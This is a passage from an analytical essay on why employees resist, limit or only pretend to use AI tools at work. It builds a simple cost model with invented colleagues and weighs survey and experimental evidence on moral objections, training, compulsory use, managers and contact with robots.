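| Colin | 10 | 0 | 15 | 25 | 20 |
| Leila | 10 | No limit | 0 | No limit | No limit |
| **Minutes kept** | | | | **20** | **30** |

Nobody uses the present assistant, because every total is above 20. Joan, Piotr and Colin start using AI when they get the better one, although Piotr is as uneasy as before and Colin's manager still jokes. Better AI can therefore lead people to use it even when their reasons for holding back had nothing to do with its quality.

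The same is true of a moral objection with a limit. Suppose Nadia, a fifth colleague, shares some of Leila's doubts and has a moral cost of 30. With 5 minutes of checking, her total under the better assistant is 35, so she still refuses. She would use the assistant if it saved more than 70 minutes. Leila would refuse however much time it saved, because her objection is consequence-insensitive.

People like Leila limit how high uptake can go. If *r* is the share of workers who would refuse AI for a task whatever the gain, and *p* is the share of the other workers for whom the gain outweighs the drawbacks, then uptake is (1 − *r*) × *p*. With *r* at 10% and *p* at 50%, uptake is 45%, and the refusers lower it by 5 percentage points. If better AI raises *p* to 90%, uptake is 81%, and the refusers lower it by 9 points. Absolute refusal lowers uptake more as AI improves because more of the refusers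 would otherwise have used it.

The ceiling applies to each task separately. Leila may be happy to let the assistant look up policy numbers, so a survey that counts any use of AI would record her as a user. The ceiling for condolence letters could be well below the ceiling for general use, and lower still in occupations where the public thinks AI should not be used.

The share of the saved time that employees keep matters as much as the amount saved. If the company took three quarters of the time that the better assistant saved, each employee would keep 15 minutes, and only Joan would use it. Some evidence suggests that workers keep little of the gain from AI. Torsten Slok and Sania Edlich of the investment firm Apollo found that after 2023, real wages in the occupations that use AI most grew 6.7 percentage points less than in others, while employment did not change significantly (described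 in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company’s AI*). The slowdown was largest in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, at 10.7%, and was not significant in the highest-paid quarter.

Slok and Edlich conclude that companies are capturing the gains, but they could match only 321 of roughly 800 occupations, and they measured exposure with data from one AI company, Anthropic. Low-paid workers also had unusually large raises just after the pandemic, and those raises might have faded without AI.

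### Whether moral scores predict behaviour

Study 4 of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* provides the most direct evidence that moral objections affect behaviour. The researchers invited back participants from two of their earlier surveys, 75 and 573 days later, and gave them a grading task in which using AI would have benefited them. Participants whose earlier moralisation score was one standard deviation higher used AI 42% less.

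If scores follow a bell curve, a person one standard deviation above the average scores higher than about 84% of people. The 42% reduction is relative, so its practical size depends on how much the average participant used AI. If the average participant used it for 50% of the grading, someone one standard deviation higher would have used it for 29%. If the average was 10%, that person would have used it for about 6%.

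The delay makes the result more convincing. People can't have adopted their moral views to justify what they did in a task they hadn't yet seen, and a view that predicts behaviour up to 19 months later is probably more than a passing mood. But the study did not change anyone's moral views, so it can't show that those views caused the lower use. People who moralise AI may also use it less because they have less practice with it or think it less accurate. Some may have doubted that AI would benefit them in the task, in which case they were acting like Joan.

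The figure also doesn't show how many people refused outright. Use would fall by 42% if everyone with a higher score cut back by about that much, or if about four in ten of them stopped altogether and the rest carried on as before. Under the rule, only those who stopped would have an unlimited moral cost. The difference matters to an employer because a better assistant would persuade people who had only cut back to use it more, but not those who had refused outright.

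Persuading people to object less might not raise use by much. If the link were entirely causal, lowering everyone's moralisation score by a full standard deviation would raise use by about 72% (1 / 0.58 = 1.72), but that would be a very large change of opinion. A shift of a fifth of a standard deviation would raise use by about 12%, similar in size to the drop that Almog found when freelancers knew that an evaluator could see their use of AI.

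The online grading task also differed from a job because no manager was watching and participants who refused AI lost only a small benefit. At work, Leila's moral score might predict her behaviour less well, because refusing could harm her appraisal, or better, because she cares more about bereaved families than about an online task.

### The reasons that non-users give

Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees in February 2026. Kemp looks at employees whose organisations make AI available and compares the reasons given by non-users with those given by infrequent users. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from the published percentages.

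| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users | Extra cases per 100 non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working as they do now | 46% | 36% | 16 |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% | 24 |
| Concerned about privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% | 8 |
| Don't believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% | 22 |

A quarter of the infrequent users say they are ethically opposed to AI, yet they use it. Their objection must be one that other considerations can outweigh, or one that applies only to certain tasks. This is a good reason not to treat the 43% as the share of non-users who would never use AI.

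The last column estimates how much each reason distinguishes the two groups. Among infrequent users, 25 in every 100 have an ethical objection. Among non-users, 43 in every 100 have one and 57 don't. If such objections had no effect on whether people use AI at all, there would be only 19 non-users with an objection for those 57 without one, so 24 in every 100 non-users are "extra". If a fifth of employees in these workplaces never use AI, ethical objections would account for non-use among about 5% of all employees, a small but noticeable reduction in uptake.

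The estimate could be too high, because some non-users may cite ethics when their main reason is habit. It could also be too low, because it ignores that ethical objections may keep some infrequent users from using AI more often. By the same method, doubts about usefulness account for nearly as much non-use as ethics does, and worries about privacy for much less, although just as many non-users mention privacy.

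The four percentages add up to 171%, so the average non-user gave 1.7 of these reasons. *Why your employees aren't using AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that employees also cited fear of being replaced and feeling unprepared. When several reasons add up, removing one may not be enough to get someone to use AI. If jokes deter someone as much as losing 15 minutes would, and a moral objection as much as losing 30, ending the jokes may change nothing, even though the person truthfully named them as a reason.

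The most common answer, "I prefer my current way of working," is also the least informative. It could mean that the person expects too little gain to bother learning the tool. It could also be a polite way of saying that they think AI is morally wrong, or that they enjoy the work it would take over.

### Training, restrictions and the design of jobs

Many employees face obstacles unrelated to their own attitudes. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard sent a survey to 100,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations between November 2023 and January 2024. According to Global Relay's *ChatGPT use depends on employer restrictions and training, study finds*, 43% said they needed training to use ChatGPT and 35% said their employer restricted it. Fewer than 10% said that a reason they didn't use it was fear of redundancy or of becoming dependent on the technology.

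About 50% to 60% of workers who thought ChatGPT could halve the time a task took them still did not intend to use it. Either they expected to keep little of the gain or something else was holding them back.

Obstacles affected 82% of financial advisers but only 37% of software developers. Customer service representatives often feared being replaced, and people whose work centres on writing said ChatGPT would make their work less enjoyable. The rule has no separate term for lost enjoyment, though one could subtract it from the gain. This loss is easy to mistake for a moral objection, since a copywriter who loves writing may defend the craft in moral terms.

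Women were 20% less likely to use ChatGPT than men in the same occupation, although they were about as optimistic about its benefits. Women more often said they needed training, while men more often cited employer restrictions and confidentiality. Humlum and Vestergaard also showed randomly chosen workers an expert's assessment of ChatGPT. Women's beliefs moved more than twice as far as men's, and they became more likely to use it, while men's behaviour did not change. Some reluctance that looks like a settled attitude may therefore come from a lack of confidence and good information.

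The fieldwork is now nearly three years old, and the restrictions have probably loosened since. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 surveys from 2023 to late 2025 and found a clear upward trend in use. Later Danish surveys by Humlum and Vestergaard, which also focused on highly exposed occupations, had some of the highest rates of use. But their follow-up work found only modest effects on organisations, so wider use had not yet brought the large savings many workers expected.

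Kemp's figures are the better guide to what happens once restrictions on AI are lifted, because they cover only workplaces where it is available. In those workplaces, ethical concerns and doubts about usefulness are the main differences between non-users and occasional users. Where AI is banned, moral objections can go unnoticed because employees don't have to refuse to use it.

The design of a job matters too. *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,257 employees of one organisation, most of them analysts, consultants and managers, to measure four features of their jobs and four ways AI might threaten them. The odds of using AI were 37% higher for each one-unit increase in the range of skills a job required, and 22% higher for each one-unit increase in autonomy, the freedom to decide how to do one's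 work.

Feeling threatened by AI mattered less. Worries about losing skills or status had no statistically significant link to whether people used AI. People who felt they were losing control over their work were slightly more likely to use it, perhaps because their employer was pressing them to. Those who thought their work was especially important to others had been using AI for less time. That would fit a careful employee like Leila, although the survey had no question about morality.

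Together, the eight measures accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how often people used AI and 4% in how long they had used it. The staff all came from one organisation and may be too alike for larger differences to appear. Even so, the result suggests that a person's job description or fear of AI explains little about why they don't use it.

### Managers as gatekeepers

A manager's reluctance can matter more than an employee's because a manager can affect a whole team's use of AI. Managers can delay access to a tool, give little time to learn it, or joke about it in ways that make using it socially uncomfortable. They also decide what happens to the time saved.

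Merritt and colleagues tested how easily managers' plans change. In November 2025, they recruited about 2,000 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom through an online research platform and showed each a two-minute video. The video summarised research on either AI's productivity benefits or its potential to displace workers. A control group saw neutral facts about AI companies. The managers then said whether they planned to expand AI in their teams and whether they would argue for it.

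The video about displacement lowered both managers' plans to adopt AI and their advocacy for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two thirds of the managers who watched it scored below the control group's average, compared with half of the control group. They saw fewer benefits in AI and more risks, and these two changes contributed about equally to the drop. They also planned to hire slightly less, so they were putting off decisions about both workers and AI more than they were choosing workers over AI.

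The productivity video had no significant effect on average, probably because over 70% of these managers felt positive about AI before the experiment. But it increased advocacy by about 0.2 standard deviations among managers whose teams rarely used AI.

Managers stated these intentions minutes after watching a video, and some will have guessed what the researchers were looking for. The video's effect may also fade once they return to their usual deadlines. Employees' fear of being replaced seems to have little connection with using AI less, so if the effect on managers is real, warnings about job losses may slow adoption mainly through them. A company that announces AI savings and staff cuts together could then make its own managers reluctant to adopt AI.

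### Pretending to use AI

When an employer orders its staff to use AI, they can use it, refuse, or adopt it symbolically, which means they agree to use it, or appear to use it, but keep working as before. For example, an employee could ask an AI assistant to summarize a file, then ignore the summary and read the file herself.

Employees will pretend to use an assistant when pretending is less bad for them than either using it or refusing. Suppose that refusing the present assistant now brings a reprimand as bad as losing 30 minutes, while opening it and ignoring its draft takes 3. Joan would pretend, because really using it would lose her 4 minutes overall (20 − 24). Piotr would use it, because he would lose only 2. Colin would lose 5 by using it, but he would use it too, because pretending would bring him the same jokes and waste 3 minutes. Leila would pretend, unless she minds deceiving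 her manager as much as deceiving a family, in which case she would refuse openly. The login records would show three or four users, but only Piotr and Colin would really be using the assistant.

Lichtenberg reports a June 2026 survey by the software-comparison site Software Finder, in which 13% of 1,005 US workers admitted to faking AI use by doing a task manually while appearing to use a tool. This probably includes people who did so only once, in which case the share who fake it regularly is smaller. Only 6% thought managers knew accurately how often employees used the tools provided.

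Usage records also miss people who hide their use of AI, perhaps by using a chatbot on their own phone. Suppose that a company of 100 people has 70 active accounts, but 9 of the account holders only pretend to use AI, and 10 people without active accounts secretly use other tools. The true number of users is 71, close to the recorded 70, but the company is wrong about 19 people and would give them the wrong training.

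Surveys avoid some of these problems, but people may overstate their use of AI where the boss wants it and understate it where colleagues disapprove. Asking about AI's effects helps a little. In Gallup's May 2026 figures, 65% of employees in organisations with AI said it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. People can do the same work faster, so that gap isn't evidence of pretence. To see whether adoption is real, an employer could check whether any of the AI's summary remains in the final document, or whether the task now takes less time.

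Openly refusing to use AI may also harm employees, though the best-known figure does not show this. Revell (2026), in *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*, reports Gallup data in which 62% of laid-off workers did not use AI. About 47% of employees didn't use it at work in August 2026, so non-users seem over-represented among those laid off. But layoffs may have been concentrated in occupations where AI is of little use, and only 1% of the laid-off workers cited AI or automation as the reason.

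### What "sabotage" surveys count

Some surveys suggest that resistance goes much further than pretending. In April 2026, the AI company Writer and the research firm Workplace Intelligence reported that 29% of employees, and 44% of Generation Z employees, admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. They surveyed 2,400 knowledge workers in the US, the UK and Europe, half of them top executives.

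"Sabotage" covers very different behaviour here. Lichtenberg lists refusing to use required tools, tampering with performance reviews, and deliberately producing poor work to make AI look bad, but also using unapproved AI tools and putting confidential company information into public ones. An employee who pastes a contract into a public chatbot creates a security risk but is hardly resisting AI. Many such employees probably like AI but prefer other tools to the ones their employer chose.

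The 29% therefore can't be used to estimate resistance, especially moral resistance. Among those who admitted to sabotage, 30% gave fear of losing their job to AI as their main motive, which is about 9% of all employees (0.29 × 0.30). Writer also sells AI systems to companies, so it has a commercial interest in persuading executives that they have a problem with unapproved tools.

Software Finder's survey also needs careful reading. Half of its respondents said they were actively resisting new AI tools, and 45% said they held back for fear of becoming replaceable. In the Danish study, fewer than 10% reported such fears, although it covered another country at an earlier date. In Software Finder's survey, resisters earned about 20% less than people who embraced AI ($65,645 against $81,526), but Lichtenberg points out that managers and other high earners tend to adopt AI first, so resistance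 may not be the cause of the lower pay.

Workers can keep adoption of a useful technology low by deliberately obstructing it. Merritt and colleagues cite research on football factories in Pakistan, where workers misled the owners about a cost-saving technology and adoption stayed low despite its clear net benefits.

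## Whether hands-on use reduces resistance

Sikorski and colleagues advised letting people try AI early and comfortably, on the assumption that trying it would change their attitude. Use could plausibly change people in three ways:

- **Corrected beliefs.** People learn what AI can and can't do. Joan would rely on the assistant more if it caught exclusions that she had missed, and less if it went on missing them.
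- **Familiarity.** AI stops feeling strange after enough use, however well it performs. Piotr might simply stop noticing that the assistant greets him by name.
- **Contact.** A friendly encounter with one AI improves a person's view of AI in general, much as getting to know one member of an unfamiliar group can reduce prejudice against the rest.

If hands-on use reduces resistance by correcting beliefs, people who got good results should use AI more afterwards than people who got bad ones. If it works through familiarity, it should affect everyone who puts in the hours. If it works through contact, the effect should depend on how pleasant the encounter was. None of these seems likely to change Leila's mind, since she already thinks the AI's letters are good.

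### Three weeks of compulsory use

The strongest evidence on lasting use comes from a 2019 trial at a large online education company in China, which Xinyu Cao, Chenshan Hu and colleagues describe in *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*. The company's sales staff booked trial classes for prospective pupils and either chose each teacher themselves or let an algorithm choose. The algorithm was a matching program, not generative AI.

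Staff used the algorithm for only about 20% of prospective pupils, mostly those least likely to sign up, according to CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?* In Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI*, Jiankun Sun, one of the researchers, describes a vicious cycle in which staff who distrust the algorithm give it the poor prospects, it then appears to perform badly, and they distrust it more.

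An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that good prospects sign up 20% of the time and poor ones 5%, whether the salesperson or the algorithm chooses the teacher. A salesperson with 50 of each gives the algorithm 16 poor prospects and 4 good ones, and handles the rest. The algorithm's success rate will be 8% and the salesperson's 13.6%, although they are equally good at choosing teachers.

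For three weeks, 59 of the 171 sales staff had to use the algorithm for every booking, 53 could not use it, and 59 could choose as before. The company enforced this through its software. Staff in the required group no longer saw a list of teachers, so they could not pretend to use the algorithm while choosing teachers themselves.

Cao's team required some employees to use the algorithm in order to compare it fairly with the staff. It won customers about as well as they did and saved them effort. Cao told CUHK Business School that the team had not expected compulsory use to have a lasting effect. But over the following month, when everyone could again choose whether to use the algorithm, the required group's use was 15.8 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. These employees also became more willing to use it for good prospects.

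In the online appendix, Cao, Hu and colleagues give more detail on the required and free-choice groups:

| | Required to use it | Free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bookings made with the algorithm before the trial | 21.3% | 21.5% |
| Average change in a worker's use, from before the trial to after it | +18.6 points | −0.3 points |
| Average change in a worker's sales rate during the trial | +1.6 points | +1.6 points |
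| Staff who left during the trial | 11 of 59 | 12 of 59 |

The effect did not differ significantly between new and experienced staff, or between those who had used the algorithm a lot and those who had barely used it. Compulsion doesn't seem to have made people leave, since about as many people in the free-choice group left.

### Learning, luck and habit

Cao and colleagues argue that workers who were required to use the algorithm learned something about it and did not merely form a habit. Those whose sales rates had improved most during the three weeks increased their use most, whereas habit alone should have led them all to keep using it to a similar extent. There was no such link in the free-choice group. Before the trial, too, workers' use of the algorithm was linked to their past use but not to how well it had worked for them.

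Some of the results that the required users learned from must have been due to luck. Sales rates rose by 1.6 points in the free-choice group as well, so the algorithm probably caused little of the improvement. The average required user made about 70 bookings in the three weeks (4,118 / 59), so a rise of 1.6 points was roughly one extra sale. A salesperson who happened to make three extra sales may have wrongly credited the algorithm, and one who had a bad June may have wrongly blamed it.

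Staff overall still ended up with a more accurate view of the algorithm. They had treated it as worse than themselves, although it was no worse. Even an unchanged sales rate was better than expected for those who thought the algorithm would reduce their sales.

Habit may have contributed more than the team's conclusion implies. In one check, the researchers measured each required user's improvement only against their earlier bookings with the algorithm. Each extra percentage point in the sales rate was then associated with about 1.2 points more use later, a link that was significant only at the 10% level. At that rate, even a five-point improvement would account for just 6 of the 19 points by which the average required user increased their use. The link was stronger on the team's main measure, and everyone in the group could see that the algorithm saved effort, so learning may explain much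 of the rest, though habit could explain some of it too.

These staff probably didn't develop algorithm aversion because they rarely saw an obvious mistake. A family may decline to buy for many reasons, and nobody can tell whether another teacher would have won them over. Joan, however, can see exactly where a summary left out an exclusion. Three weeks of compulsory use might therefore harden her view, and it should if the assistant really is unreliable. Experience doesn't always win people over. CUHK Business School cites a 2026 survey by WalkMe, which sells software to help companies adopt technology, in which more than half of white-collar employees abandoned their AI tools and went back to manual work.

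Cao and colleagues recorded bookings, sales and length of service, but not attitudes. Few people would think it wrong for an algorithm to choose the teacher of a trial class, so there were probably few moral objections to overcome. The trial shows that experience can overcome doubts like Joan's, but not whether it would overcome Leila's objection.

Employers would also struggle to copy the design with generative AI. A company can remove a list of teachers from a screen, but it can't easily stop employees from opening an AI assistant and ignoring its draft. Cao warns that staff who feel pressured without knowing why may resist more.

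### Copilot at a research organisation

Evidence on generative AI itself is weaker. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (Schmidt, Petzolt and colleagues, 2026) studied the introduction of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, at a large German research organisation. The organisation gave 550 employees a licence in May 2024. The researchers surveyed 106 of them in November and December 2024 and 90 in March and April 2025. Employees rated statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree).

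| | Scientists, late 2024 | Scientists, spring 2025 | Administrators, late 2024 | Administrators, spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 0.42 | 1.09 | 0.94 | 1.35 |
| Easy to use | 0.74 | 1.31 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Good output | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Runs reliably | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.15 |

The scientists began with more doubts but later largely caught up. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the scientists learned which tasks Copilot suited, since their ratings of its usefulness rose while their ratings of its technical reliability stayed the same. That would mean they had corrected their beliefs about the tool. However, they came to think less of Copilot as a source of feedback on their work, presumably because they had tried it.

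The administrators' ratings of usefulness rose nearly as much as the scientists', relative to the spread of each group's answers (0.38 standard deviations, against 0.42). Only the scientists' gain was statistically significant, but there were fewer administrators, so a gain of the same size was harder to detect. The difference between the groups is clearer on ease of use, where the administrators' ratings stayed almost flat.

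The rise also has other possible explanations. Few people answered both surveys, and the second group may have been keener on Copilot because employees who had given up on it had little reason to answer again. Microsoft also updated the product eight times during the survey period, so it may have become more useful. The first survey came six months after employees received their licences, too late to record first impressions.

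The questionnaire covered usefulness, ease, quality, reliability and harm from mistakes, but not whether employees thought using Copilot was morally wrong. Use was voluntary, so an employee with a strong moral objection could have avoided Copilot and ignored the survey. At most, the study shows that employees' practical doubts decreased.

### Ten minutes of training

A randomised trial with law students avoids the problem of who chooses to answer. Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, gave 164 students an exam on spotting the legal issues in a set of facts. One group had no AI, another could use a chatbot, and a third could use it after about ten minutes of training.

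Training raised the share of students who used the chatbot from 26% to 41%. Trained students also scored 0.27 grade points higher than students who had access without training, about a third of a letter grade. Access alone did not improve grades, and students who had it wrote shorter answers than students with no AI.

Chen and Bao estimate that training worked mostly by persuading more students to use the chatbot, and less by making existing users better at it, though they acknowledge that their estimates of the two effects are very uncertain. Only 15 in every 100 students started using the chatbot because of the training. If they accounted for the whole 0.27-point difference in grades, they must have gained an average of about 1.8 grade points (0.27 / 0.15), or nearly two letter grades, which is hard to believe. More likely, the training also helped students who would have used the chatbot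 anyway, or the measured gain is partly chance.

Even after training, 59% of the students did not use the chatbot. Chen and Bao suggest that concerns about reliability hold lawyers back, and a short demonstration could address those. The training could also have eased guilt, because when the people running an exam teach students to use a chatbot, they make it clear that using it isn't cheating. The trial measured use and grades, so it can't show whether students stopped doubting the chatbot or stopped feeling guilty about using it.

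### Trials that measure guilt

Osea Giuntella and colleagues have designed an experiment that could separate these. *Making Workers AI Ready* (2026), its entry in the American Economic Association's register of randomised trials, describes a plan to recruit about 3,000 US workers and give each a writing or coding task for which AI is optional. Before the task, a random half will read that AI can raise productivity. Separately, a random half will read that they are free to use AI or not, and that the choice won't affect their pay. The productivity message addresses an objection like Joan's, while the permission addresses Colin's worry about being judged.

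The team also asks about guilt, perceived cheating and ethical concerns. It asks about guilt and ethical concerns before participants see either message, so the trial should show whether reassurance works on people who already have moral qualms. *Behavioral Interventions and AI Adoption Among Workers (Germany)* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) describes a smaller version with up to 1,000 German workers. The two registry entries, from April and May 2026, contain no results.

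When the US trial's results come, they may be least precise for workers with serious ethical concerns, the group of most interest here. With 3,000 workers, the trial can reliably detect a difference in AI use as small as about 5 percentage points. If a quarter of them have such concerns, the smallest difference it can reliably detect within that group is about 10 points, because a quarter of the sample gives half the precision. A few sentences of reassurance seem unlikely to have an effect that large.

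Participants only read messages and don't have to use AI, so the experiment tests persuasion more than hands-on use. The team hopes to survey them again if it finds the money, which could show whether attitudes change over a longer period.

### Meeting a robot

The idea that contact with AI might work like contact between people draws on the psychologist Gordon Allport's contact hypothesis. In 1954, he proposed that contact between members of different groups can, under the right conditions, reduce hostility between them.

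In *The effect of direct and extended contact on attitudes towards social robots*, Sarda Gou, Webb and Prescott (2021) tested whether contact can improve attitudes towards robots as it can between groups of people, reasoning that people often treat computers as if they were human. They recruited 40 pairs of people who knew each other, mostly friends. In half of the pairs, one person spent up to five minutes in a pretend shop with Pepper, a humanoid robot that recommended shampoo, and then recorded a video about it, which the other person watched. The remaining pairs had no contact with a robot, in person or on video.

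Everyone filled in the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale, which runs from 1 (most positive) to 5 (most negative), before and after. The average fell from 2.82 to 2.48 among the 20 people who met Pepper, and from 2.80 to 2.79 among those who only answered the questions twice. Friends who watched the video barely changed their answers (2.75 to 2.74). Their results did change on a test of how quickly people pair pictures of robots with pleasant or unpleasant words, which is meant to detect attitudes that people don't report. A second study, with 46 people and a smaller robot that recommended films, found the same pattern for the video.

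Meeting the robot had a real but limited effect. The researchers measured it within minutes and don't know whether it lasts or changes behaviour. People who have just met a researcher's robot may also guess that they are supposed to like it. The result also doesn't show that friendly contact was the cause. Only 3 of the 80 participants had ever interacted with a humanoid robot, so many probably had films in mind when they first answered. Meeting a polite robot shop assistant may have corrected their idea of what robots are like.

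Bağcı, Akay and colleagues (2026), in *'Human-Robot (Fast) Friendship' as a tool to improve attitudes towards robots*, come closer to isolating the effect of contact. Their participants and a humanoid robot told each other about themselves, a method psychologists use to make strangers feel close quickly. In the second of two studies, with 148 members of the public, this group trusted robots more, felt more sympathy for them, and in turn had more positive attitudes than people who had no contact or were only in the same room as the robot. Neither comparison group talked with the robot, so the study can't show whether the personal disclosures mattered or whether any conversation would have had the same effect.

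### How far the robot results apply to software

These results probably apply only weakly to AI assistants at work. Most office workers have already come across a chatbot, so using an assistant for the first time is less novel to them, and they have fewer fears from films that it could dispel. A robot's face and body may also make it easier to feel sympathy for.

Some employees dislike the friendly manner that helped in these experiments. An assistant that told Piotr about itself would annoy him more than the current one does. Some employees who worked with Team Agent for months found its praise and emojis fake.

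The contact hypothesis is also about prejudice, where the hostile person is usually mistaken about the members of the other group and treats them unfairly. An objection to AI needn't involve any such mistake or unfairness. Leila has nothing against the assistant, and liking it wouldn't change what she thinks the company owes a bereaved family. The attitude scale for robots doesn't measure whether people think using a robot is wrong. So the evidence here shows that a pleasant encounter can reduce unease, at least for a few minutes, but its effect on moral objections remains untested.

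### Help that feels like criticism

Some ways of introducing people to AI could make them less willing to use it. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) asked 761 US workers to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. Help came from either ChatGPT or a colleague, and the worker either had or hadn't asked for it. They rated how much the help made them question their own competence, which the paper calls self-threat, and how willing they would be to accept it.

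| | Self-threat | Willingness to accept | Likelihood of future use (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague, asked for help | 1.83 | 6.24 | 80 |
| ChatGPT, asked for help | 2.37 | 5.43 | 66 |
| Colleague, offered unasked | 2.83 | 5.46 | 73 |
| ChatGPT, offered unasked | 2.70 | 4.91 | 57 |

Unrequested help felt more threatening than requested help, whether it came from ChatGPT or from Taylor, a colleague. People who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help or use it again. Even when people had asked for help, it felt more threatening from ChatGPT than from Taylor, perhaps because asking a colleague for a favour is part of a normal exchange and the worker can return it one day.

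In a second experiment, 571 workers imagined an AI inside PowerPoint that either waited for a request, offered help and asked permission, or drafted the slides without asking. Workers found the offer no less threatening than the unrequested draft (2.93 against 2.84, compared with 2.47 for requested help).

All the threat scores were fairly low, and for ChatGPT the difference between requested and unrequested help was small. Participants were also imagining a single encounter, so the experiments can't show whether the feeling of threat would last through a month of use or stop anyone from using AI. Harari and Amir chose the presentation because it reflects on a person's ability. Cao's sales staff were handing over a more routine choice, which may be one reason requiring them to do so went smoothly.

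Discomfort with AI matters more if it leads people to hide their reluctance. In HRD's *Why employees fake AI adoption, and how you can win them over*, the Harvard professors Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang argue that AI can threaten people's sense of competence, so they appear to accept it when they haven't. If they are right, an employer that turns on pop-up suggestions for everybody may increase apparent acceptance without increasing use. A better first step would be to let employees ask AI for help with work they don't take pride in.

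Harari and Amir asked about competence and usefulness, so their experiments provide no evidence about moral objections. They do show that using AI can create a new reason to resist it.

### When knowing more makes AI less appealing

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) gave people a multiple-choice test about AI and found that those with higher scores were generally less willing to use it or already used it less. By contrast, all 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company had said they would aim AI products at the customers who knew more. The test results suggest that if experience with AI reduces resistance, it does not do so simply by improving people's understanding.

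In a study of 234 undergraduates, those who scored lower on a test of AI knowledge were more inclined to use a chatbot for their assignments. In another study, of 401 adults, those who scored lower had used AI tools more often over the previous six months. Tully and colleagues think this is because AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works, particularly when it does something that seems to need a human mind, such as judging whether a joke is funny.

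The link is mostly modest. By a calculation from the published statistics, test scores account for about 5% of the variation in the students' willingness to use a chatbot, and for between 0.5% and 10% in the larger surveys of individuals. The link also depends on the task. In the last study, people with lower scores were keener on AI for tasks such as writing an opinion piece, and people with higher scores for tasks such as checking facts.

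That reversal makes these results easier to reconcile with the trials. Choosing a teacher from a list is closer to checking facts than to writing an opinion piece, so greater understanding should increase use. For condolence letters, a course on how language models work might make employees less willing to use one, because they would stop imagining any sympathy behind the words. But Tully and colleagues compared people who already differed in knowledge rather than teaching anyone, so this is a guess about the effect of teaching. Cao's sales staff also learned something different, which was how well AI did their own job rather than how it works.

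Keeping employees uninformed about AI would be a poor way to increase its adoption. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), a summary for marketers, notes that presenting AI as magical may lead people to overestimate what it can do. An insurance assessor who overestimates AI, for example, may stop checking its summaries.

In a follow-up survey by Tully and colleagues, people with lower test scores judged it less ethical to have AI do various tasks, although low scorers were generally keener to have AI do them. This suggests that a person can disapprove of AI and still be attracted to it, which would fit Kemp's finding that a quarter of infrequent users say they are ethically opposed. The survey doesn't show how using AI affects moral judgements.

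### Whether use could change a moral objection

None of these studies reports whether people's moral judgement of AI changed after they used it. Hands-on use could plausibly remove an objection based on a mistake. If Leila thought the assistant invented fond memories of the dead, she might learn from an hour of using it that it uses only what she types. Her main objection would remain, and watching a moving letter appear in two seconds could easily strengthen it.

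Compulsory use seems less likely than voluntary use to change an employee's values. Self-perception theory implies that someone who chooses to use AI every day may conclude that she must be fine with it, whereas someone whose manager requires it can attribute her behaviour to the requirement.

Starting with tasks Leila doesn't mind might work better. She could use the assistant to look up policy numbers for a few months. If Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues are right that people's moral views of different uses of AI reflect a general sentiment about AI, becoming comfortable with one use might soften her view of the others. But it shouldn't soften an objection that is specifically about deceiving families.

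A rise in use after such a trial would not be enough to show that resistance had fallen, because people can give in without changing their minds. Employers or researchers could repeat Cao's design with a generative assistant and add the two questions that set Leila apart from Joan and Piotr: whether an employee would still object to a better assistant, and whether they think a colleague would be wrong to use it. They would ask both before the trial and again a month after everyone is free to choose whether to use the assistant. If Leila used it more but gave the same answers, she would be using it despite still objecting.

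## Team tasks and games with AI

The AGAWA team's advice to employers depends on the prediction that people who solve a problem with AI as part of a team, or play a cooperative game with it, will be more willing to work with it later. Unlike practising alone, a shared task lets colleagues see one another using AI, which might ease a worry like Colin's. But if the task goes badly, the whole team sees that too.

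A fair test of the prediction needs a comparison group that does the same task without AI, because a day away from routine work can improve anyone's mood. It also needs to measure attitudes before and after the task and record later use of AI at work.

Four experiments come closest to this topic. In one, *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) had staff at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. In another, *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of getting employees at the clothing retailer Gap Inc. to work with Microsoft's Copilot.

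The other two experiments used games. In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) replaced one member of some teams with an automated player. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) told some groups that one of their members was an AI.

| | Comparison group | Attitudes before and after | Later use at work |
|---|---|---|---|
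| *The Cybernetic Teammate* | Yes: same task without AI | Partly: emotions and expected use of AI | No |
| Farach and colleagues | Partly: everyone had AI | No: beliefs first measured after the shared task | No |
| *Super Mario Meets AI* | Yes: teams that kept both people | Yes: surveys halfway through and at the end | No |
| Mutzner and colleagues | Yes: groups told that everyone was human | No: only afterwards | No |

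### Enjoying a day with AI

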